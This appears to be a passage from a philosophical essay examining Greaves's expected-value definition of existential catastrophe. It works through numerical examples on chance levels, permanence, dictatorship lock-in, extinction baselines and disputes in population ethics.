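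With Kennedy's upper figure and the same assumption about extinction, the end of the crisis would have been a eucatastrophe although nothing before it was a catastrophe. Expected value falls from 100 to 50, which just fails to be a catastrophe at α = 50%. The recovery to 100 adds 50, which equals the whole of the existing expected value, so it qualifies as a eucatastrophe by Greaves's definition.

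It is odd to say that an existential catastrophe took place in a week when no war broke out. "Near miss" seems more natural, as it does for the doomsday device that fails to go off. But the other description has some merit, since a government that knowingly created a 60% chance of extinction would have done something terrible even if everyone survived.

Near misses are also evidence about chances, which is useful because we can't rerun October 1962 to see how often it ends in war. Hellman compares the risk of nuclear war to a weighted coin tossed sixty-six times without landing on the side that means war. If every toss fell flat immediately, that would suggest a very low chance of war, but if some teetered on the edge first, as in 1962, the chance was probably higher.

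In the 2015 discussion, one participant was asked for a past event that was nearly an existential catastrophe. He or she suggested the prehistoric eruption of Toba, a supervolcano in Indonesia, and said that about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans survived. Another participant doubted that the eruption had removed most of humanity's expected value. The reply was that if the probability of extinction was P before and during the eruption, humanity lost a share P of its expected future value. The second participant accepted this "looking from before the event".

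The argument is correct if extinction would have destroyed everything and P was otherwise negligible, but P is unknown. Researchers dispute whether Toba caused a population collapse, and the commenter gave no source for the number of survivors. If the chance of extinction was 5%, the eruption was far from an existential catastrophe, but if it was 60%, the eruption met the lower threshold for one.

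Toba also shows an advantage of using chances. Nobody alive at the time had evidence about humanity's long-term future that we could now reconstruct, and people today know that humanity survived. The chance of extinction after the eruption, if there was one, depended on things like food supplies and population size, so we don't need to choose an evaluator.

### Which level of description counts

Greaves's main objection to the chance-based definition is that it is unclear which level above microphysics should supply the chances. There are many such levels, including those of chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences.

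Whether the crisis counts as an existential catastrophe can depend on how we choose to describe it. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* sets out three models of the crisis, which explain it through rational choice, organisational routines and bargaining within governments. According to an analysis published by the United States Institute of Peace, all three leave out the unforeseen incidents that upset both leaders' calculations. Suppose the chance of war was 10% when we consider only the leaders' aims and options, and 60% when we include everything that could go wrong at sea and in the air. If war meant extinction, the crisis was an existential catastrophe at α = 50% on the second description but not on the first. On a description detailed enough to settle what each person would do, the chance of war was zero throughout.

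Part of this problem may be less serious than it looks. Glynn distinguishes different levels of description from incomplete descriptions at the same level. For example, we can't explain recent climate change without mentioning industry, so he treats climatology and economic sociology as two parts of one higher-level description. Similarly, a model of the leaders' choices that ignores their navies is probably an incomplete account of the crisis, in which case the 10% isn't a rival chance. But this distinction doesn't tell us whether to include the president's brain chemistry.

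Greaves sees three possible responses. First, one level may be privileged for this purpose. Second, whether something is an existential catastrophe may be relative to a level, just as List and Pivato take chance in general to be, with no level privileged. Third, we could drop these chances and return to evidential probabilities. She finds the first two plausible but undeveloped.

We could develop the first by starting from Lewis's demand, quoted in Price's (2011) *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, that nothing should count as chance unless knowing it could constrain rational belief. We could then use the most detailed level that anyone at the time could have known about. That would include the weapons in Cuba and the technology behind the secret lock-in, since some people knew about both, but not the position of every molecule. The boundary would be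 vague, and better instruments would move it.

Greaves tentatively prefers evidential probabilities with imaging because she thinks that using objective chances, which are relative to levels, is unhelpfully complicated. This reason is weaker than it first appears, because evidential probabilities are already relative to an evaluator and a time, and her own definition also uses chances. Counterfactual imaging moves probability according to the chances that would hold if the event happened, and she doesn't discuss which level those chances belong to.

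A better argument for her preference is that imaging usually gives the same answer at every level. Suppose that a full recovery after a nuclear war would be worth 100, and that without recovery the future would be worth nothing. In terms of higher-level chances, recovery might have a 30% chance. Under deterministic physics, recovery would be either certain or impossible, and our evidence makes it 30% likely to be certain. Imaging gives an expected value of 30 after the war in both cases, because under determinism it averages over the evaluator's uncertainty about the details instead of over chances. The chance-based definition doesn't average over that uncertainty, so it gives 30 at the higher level and either 100 or 0 at the deterministic level.

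## Short-lived mass suffering: permanence and the extinction baseline

After choosing the probabilities, we still have to decide which kinds of loss count. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who, this century, creates an astronomical number of people who are tortured for their whole lives. They outnumber everyone we should expect to live from 2200 onwards. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 the world returns to normal.

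She gives no figures, so suppose the future is worth 100 without the sadist, the suffering is worth −150 and extinction is worth 0. If the sadist acts, the future is worth 100 − 150 = −50. That loss of 150 is 150% of the loss from extinction, so if the definition left out the word "permanent", this event would be an existential catastrophe at any α.

Greaves adds the word "permanent" to exclude enormous but brief collapses in well-being, though she doesn't think they would be any less bad than extinction. She excludes them for the practical reason that the scenarios people actually worry about all depress welfare for the whole of humanity's possible future, and a narrower definition directs attention to those scenarios. Bostrom's definition already includes "permanent", and she reports that Ord intends the same condition although his wording omits it.

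The narrower definition could mislead someone who follows Bostrom's maxipok rule and tries only to make existential catastrophes less likely. Suppose there is a 1% chance of the sadist and a separate 1% chance of extinction, and we can eliminate only one. Stopping the sadist adds about 1.5 to expected value and preventing extinction adds about 1, but someone following the rule would prevent extinction.

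The sadist's act does count as a "suffering catastrophe". *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* uses this term for an event that involves suffering on an astronomical scale, and notes that such an event need not destroy humanity's potential. The chance of one is an "s-risk". The Center on Long-Term Risk used to define s-risks by comparison with all the suffering that has existed on Earth so far, but now compares them with expected future suffering. A former staff member explained that the old wording could apply to a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still had occasional headaches.

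### Two ways for a loss to be permanent

Greaves notes that "permanent" has two readings. On one, we evaluate a fixed period, such as everything from the 2020s onwards. It will then always be true that the sadist destroyed most of that period's expected value. But once any loss has happened, it will always be true that it happened, so "permanent" excludes no losses on this reading.

We could instead ask, for every later time, how much of the value of the future *from then on* has gone. To put this as a formula, which she doesn't do, let V_t be the value of everything that happens from time t onwards. The loss from C is permanent if, for every later t at which humanity could still exist,

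E[V_t,p] − E[V_t,p_C] > α(E[V_t,p] − E[V_t,p_X]).

From 2200 onwards, the left side is zero for the sadist's act, because the future is as good as it would have been without the act. The right side is still positive, so the act fails the test. Extinction passes because it removes everything of value at every later time.

Vasco Grilo welcomes the permanence condition because it excludes a case that matters to him, human extinction followed by the evolution of another intelligent, sentient species. On his own figures, though, the condition isn't needed to exclude this case. If value accrued evenly over the billion years he allows, the average wait of 132 million years would remove about 13% of it, too little to count as an existential catastrophe.

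### A dictatorship that might end

The permanence condition seems to bring back the problem that led Cotton-Barratt and Ord to use expected value. If humanity later escapes from a dictatorship, the loss wasn't permanent, so it seems we would again have to wait to find out whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe.

Greaves doesn't discuss this problem, but we can avoid it by judging permanence with the same imaged probabilities that we use to measure the loss. Permanence then depends on how much expected value the takeover removes from each later period, given the evidence available beforehand, not on how long the regime actually lasts.

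Suppose, as before, that a free future is worth 100, a lasting dictatorship is worth 2 and the overall chance of escape is 1%. Suppose also that value accrues evenly over time. At any later date, there is at most a 1% chance that humanity has already escaped or ever will, so the rest of the future is worth at most 2.98% of what it would have been worth without the takeover. The loss is permanent in the required sense because it is at least 97% whichever later date we count from. Even if someone overthrows the regime after fifty years, the takeover was still an existential catastrophe given the earlier evidence.

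The result is different if 1% is the chance of escape in each century. Suppose humanity would otherwise have had 10,000 years of freedom, and life under the regime is worth 2% as much. Humanity then has a 63% chance of escaping before those 10,000 years are over. The takeover removes about 62% of total expected value, which passes the ordinary test at α = 50%. But from 4,000 years after the takeover onwards, it removes slightly under half of the expected value, because the regime may well have fallen by then. The takeover therefore fails the permanence test.

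That seems too strict. We could require the loss to remain large for only *most* of humanity's possible future, which would still exclude the sadist. But this would add a second vague threshold alongside α. The takeover in the example above would also still not meet the condition, since the loss remains above half for only about 4,000 of the 10,000 years. Someone who wants to count that takeover would have to require a shorter period or drop the condition.

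### When extinction would be no loss

The sadist case does not affect the right side of the inequality, which is α times the loss from immediate, painless extinction. This is a sensible benchmark only if that loss is large.

Suppose the future is worth less than extinction, and let C be an event that makes no difference to expected value, such as someone's dropping a teaspoon. Then

E[V,p] − E[V,p_C] = 0,

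α(E[V,p] − E[V,p_X]) < 0.

Dropping the teaspoon causes a loss of zero, which is greater than any negative threshold, so it is an existential catastrophe. Even some improvements qualify. If the future is worth −40 and extinction 0, the threshold at α = 50% is −20. An event that raises expected value by 10 counts as a loss of −10, which is greater than −20.

The test already becomes too easy to pass when extinction would be only slightly bad.

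| Loss from extinction | What counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50% |
|---|---|
| 100 | Any loss above 50 |
| 1 | Any loss above 0.5 |
| 0 | Any loss at all |
| −40 | Any loss, no change, or any improvement below 20 |

The second row could apply to an evaluator who isn't a pessimist. Suppose an evaluator gives equal chances to a future worth 100 and one worth −98, so expected value is 1. An event that raises the chance of the bad future from 50% to 50.3% lowers expected value from 1 to about 0.4, which makes it an existential catastrophe by this test. The evaluator thinks an enormous amount is at stake, but the baseline is small because the good and bad possibilities nearly cancel.

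Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad and says that we would otherwise need another benchmark. She leaves open how to construct one, because the details probably depend on *why* extinction would not be so bad.

Her one example concerns people who think extinction wouldn't be bad because humans do so much harm to other animals. They could set the benchmark by the intrinsic value of human lives alone. Suppose those lives are worth 60 and the harm to animals is worth −100, so the whole future is worth −40. The benchmark is 60, so an event must remove more than 30 to count at α = 50%. A dictatorship that lowered human welfare by 45 and left animals as they were would count, but dropping a teaspoon would not. Extinction wouldn't count either, as these people should expect, since they think it would be an improvement overall.

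### Who denies that extinction would be a great loss

The assumption is most natural for people who think the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. On that view, extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents so many good lives.

Person-affecting views focus on how events affect particular people, and many of them give no weight to the good lives of people who will never exist. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) quotes Bostrom's observation that, on such a view, extinction would be bad "only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse". The simplest version counts only people alive now. If 8 billion people have 40 years left on average, they would lose 320 billion years of life in an extinction. A pandemic that killed 60% of them at random would pass the test at α = 50%, even if the survivors' grandchildren rebuilt everything. If we add the permanence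 condition, even extinction fails the test. Everyone alive today would be dead within two centuries anyway, so on this view extinction causes no loss of value after that.

The same post points out that the loss could be much larger if technology extends lives. If people now alive had a 10% chance of living another 10,000 years, extinction would deprive them of at least 8 trillion years of life, 25 times the earlier figure.

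Another view in population ethics, the Asymmetry, holds that we ought to avoid creating additional bad lives but are not required to create additional good ones (Thomas 2019, *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*). If we read this as a claim about value, future good lives add nothing to an outcome and future bad lives make it worse. A future in which 95% of people live well and 5% live badly would then be worse than no future. But this reading is disputable, and one of the papers underlying Mogensen (2023), *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, argues that the Asymmetry does not support antinatalism.

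Antinatalists hold that it is bad to bring people into existence. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) discusses Jeff McMahan's remark that some theorists consider human extinction good, and adds that surely only a few do. Mogensen cites David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, or even no more conscious life. Mogensen also cites Todd May, who thinks we should take seriously the idea that extinction would be desirable, because humans torment so many animals and will probably continue to.

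Views that give strong priority to reducing suffering can, but need not, lead to the same conclusion. Mogensen has examined a view on which no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently terrible suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on the weight of suffering* replies that someone who holds this view can combine it with other principles and deny that extinction would be desirable all things considered. It adds that one may reasonably doubt that extinction is bad, especially if it resulted from people choosing not to have children. Such a view is a problem for Greaves's formula whatever baseline we use, because the formula requires adding happiness and suffering on a single scale, and we can't do that if happiness can never outweigh the worst suffering.

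Disagreement about extinction is therefore wider than the number of antinatalists suggests. Derek Parfit, one of the most influential writers on future generations, leaned towards thinking the future would be worth having, but Mogensen notes that Parfit wrote only that our descendants "might" make it very good. But Greaves points out that extinction could be enormously bad for reasons unrelated to total welfare. Ord, quoted by Convergence Analysis, argues for example that humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, so without us nobody would be trying to make the world better.

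### Whether the definition favours one group's values

If the verdict depends on V, people who disagree about V will disagree about what counts as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the field to one group's values. They call the dominant outlook "techno-utopian" and describe it as a combination of total utilitarianism, strong concern for the far future, and transhumanism (the view that there is value in exploring posthuman ways of living). To show how unusual this outlook is, they cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, a much broader view than total utilitarianism.

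Their most effective example is a future in which humans live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom's early work classes this with extinction by nuclear war, since in neither case does humanity reach technological maturity. Under an expected-value definition, whether it counts as an existential catastrophe depends on who is judging. Suppose the expected value of the future is currently 100. Someone who hopes for settlements across the galaxy might value the billion years at 5, so locking in that future would be a loss of 95%. Someone who cares most about equality and security might value it at 110 and would welcome it.

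Cremer and Kemp concede that definitions by potential or expected value are, in theory, neutral between these two people. But they object that in practice these definitions still bring in techno-utopian values without saying so. Ord, for example, treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they think he doesn't explain why someone who values virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They prefer Bostrom's openness about his values, which readers can then more easily reject or correct for. They also doubt Ord's plan to make humanity safe first and reflect on its potential afterwards, because we can't tell which futures to guard against until we know what we value.

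Part of this had already come up in the 2015 discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report. A commenter complained that the definition depends entirely on "value", which they called "opaque, slippery" and open to wildly different interpretations. The commenter said that, for Christians, an irrefutable discovery that the story of Jesus was a hoax would be an existential catastrophe. One author replied that value is "deliberately subjective" and that he thought it appropriate for the verdict to depend on one's moral framework. Another participant added that a world war might seem good to some believers in the Rapture.

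The hoax example is weaker than it looks, because it is another case of bad news. If there is no eternal life, the discovery doesn't take it away. On Greaves's definition, we would count only what the discovery changed, such as the loss of a faith that believers value for its own sake.

The author's reply is enough to defend the definition, but not every use of it. Two people can use the formula with different values and see exactly where they disagree. But an organisation that publishes a single probability of "existential catastrophe" has chosen a V, and readers can't tell how much the figure depends on that choice. The organisation could answer much of Cremer and Kemp's objection by stating its V or giving results for several. A takeover that made nearly everyone miserable would probably count as an existential catastrophe under all of them, but the billion quiet years would not.

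Cremer and Kemp also say that the definitions are too ambiguous for replicable risk assessment. They ask, for instance, how much value must be lost and how likely it must be that the loss is permanent. Greaves's version is less ambiguous because it requires a stated α and, if we judge permanence within the imaged probabilities, doesn't need a separate cutoff for how likely permanence must be.

### Defining catastrophe without mentioning value

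We could try to avoid the dispute with a purely descriptive definition, one that uses no evaluative concepts. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord each suggested this might have advantages. It might make existential risk easier to discuss in scientific settings that discourage evaluative language. It would also work differently when people disagree about values.

She isn't persuaded by either point. Scientists can study particular events, such as a permanent dictatorship, in neutral terms, even if their reason for studying them is evaluative. Cremer and Kemp similarly recommend separating the study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society.

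The choice of definition only changes what people disagree about. Suppose an antinatalist and a total utilitarian discuss an asteroid that would kill everyone. If "existential catastrophe" means extinction, they agree that the impact would be one but disagree about whether it would be bad. If it means a great loss of value, they agree that existential catastrophes are bad but disagree about whether the impact would be one. Greaves doesn't think either definition is clearly better for discussion. Convergence Analysis concedes that Ord's definition leaves some room for the first kind of disagreement, since in theory an existential catastrophe might not be bad at all.

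Greaves knows of no existing definition that is purely descriptive, apart from extinction, which is too narrow. But we can make a definition more descriptive by replacing some evaluative words with a description of the events we think matter most. Her permanence condition does this, and she mentions two others, requiring that the loss be irreversible or that it come from badly managed new technology. Each condition makes the definition more informative but less general. It also depends on the beliefs of whoever adds it, so someone who thought a sadist of this kind was a real danger would have good reason to leave "permanent" out.

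Even "extinction" is hard to apply without making value judgements. In the 2015 discussion, one participant said that Christians would regard forcibly uploading everyone's mind to computers as extinction, and another said that total uploading wouldn't be extinction. Mogensen thinks how we define "humanity" in such cases ultimately depends on our ethical commitments. Someone who wants to conserve humanity as it is will probably require future people to resemble us in body and mind, whereas someone who cares more about which values govern the future could accept very alien descendants, provided they became alien for good reasons.
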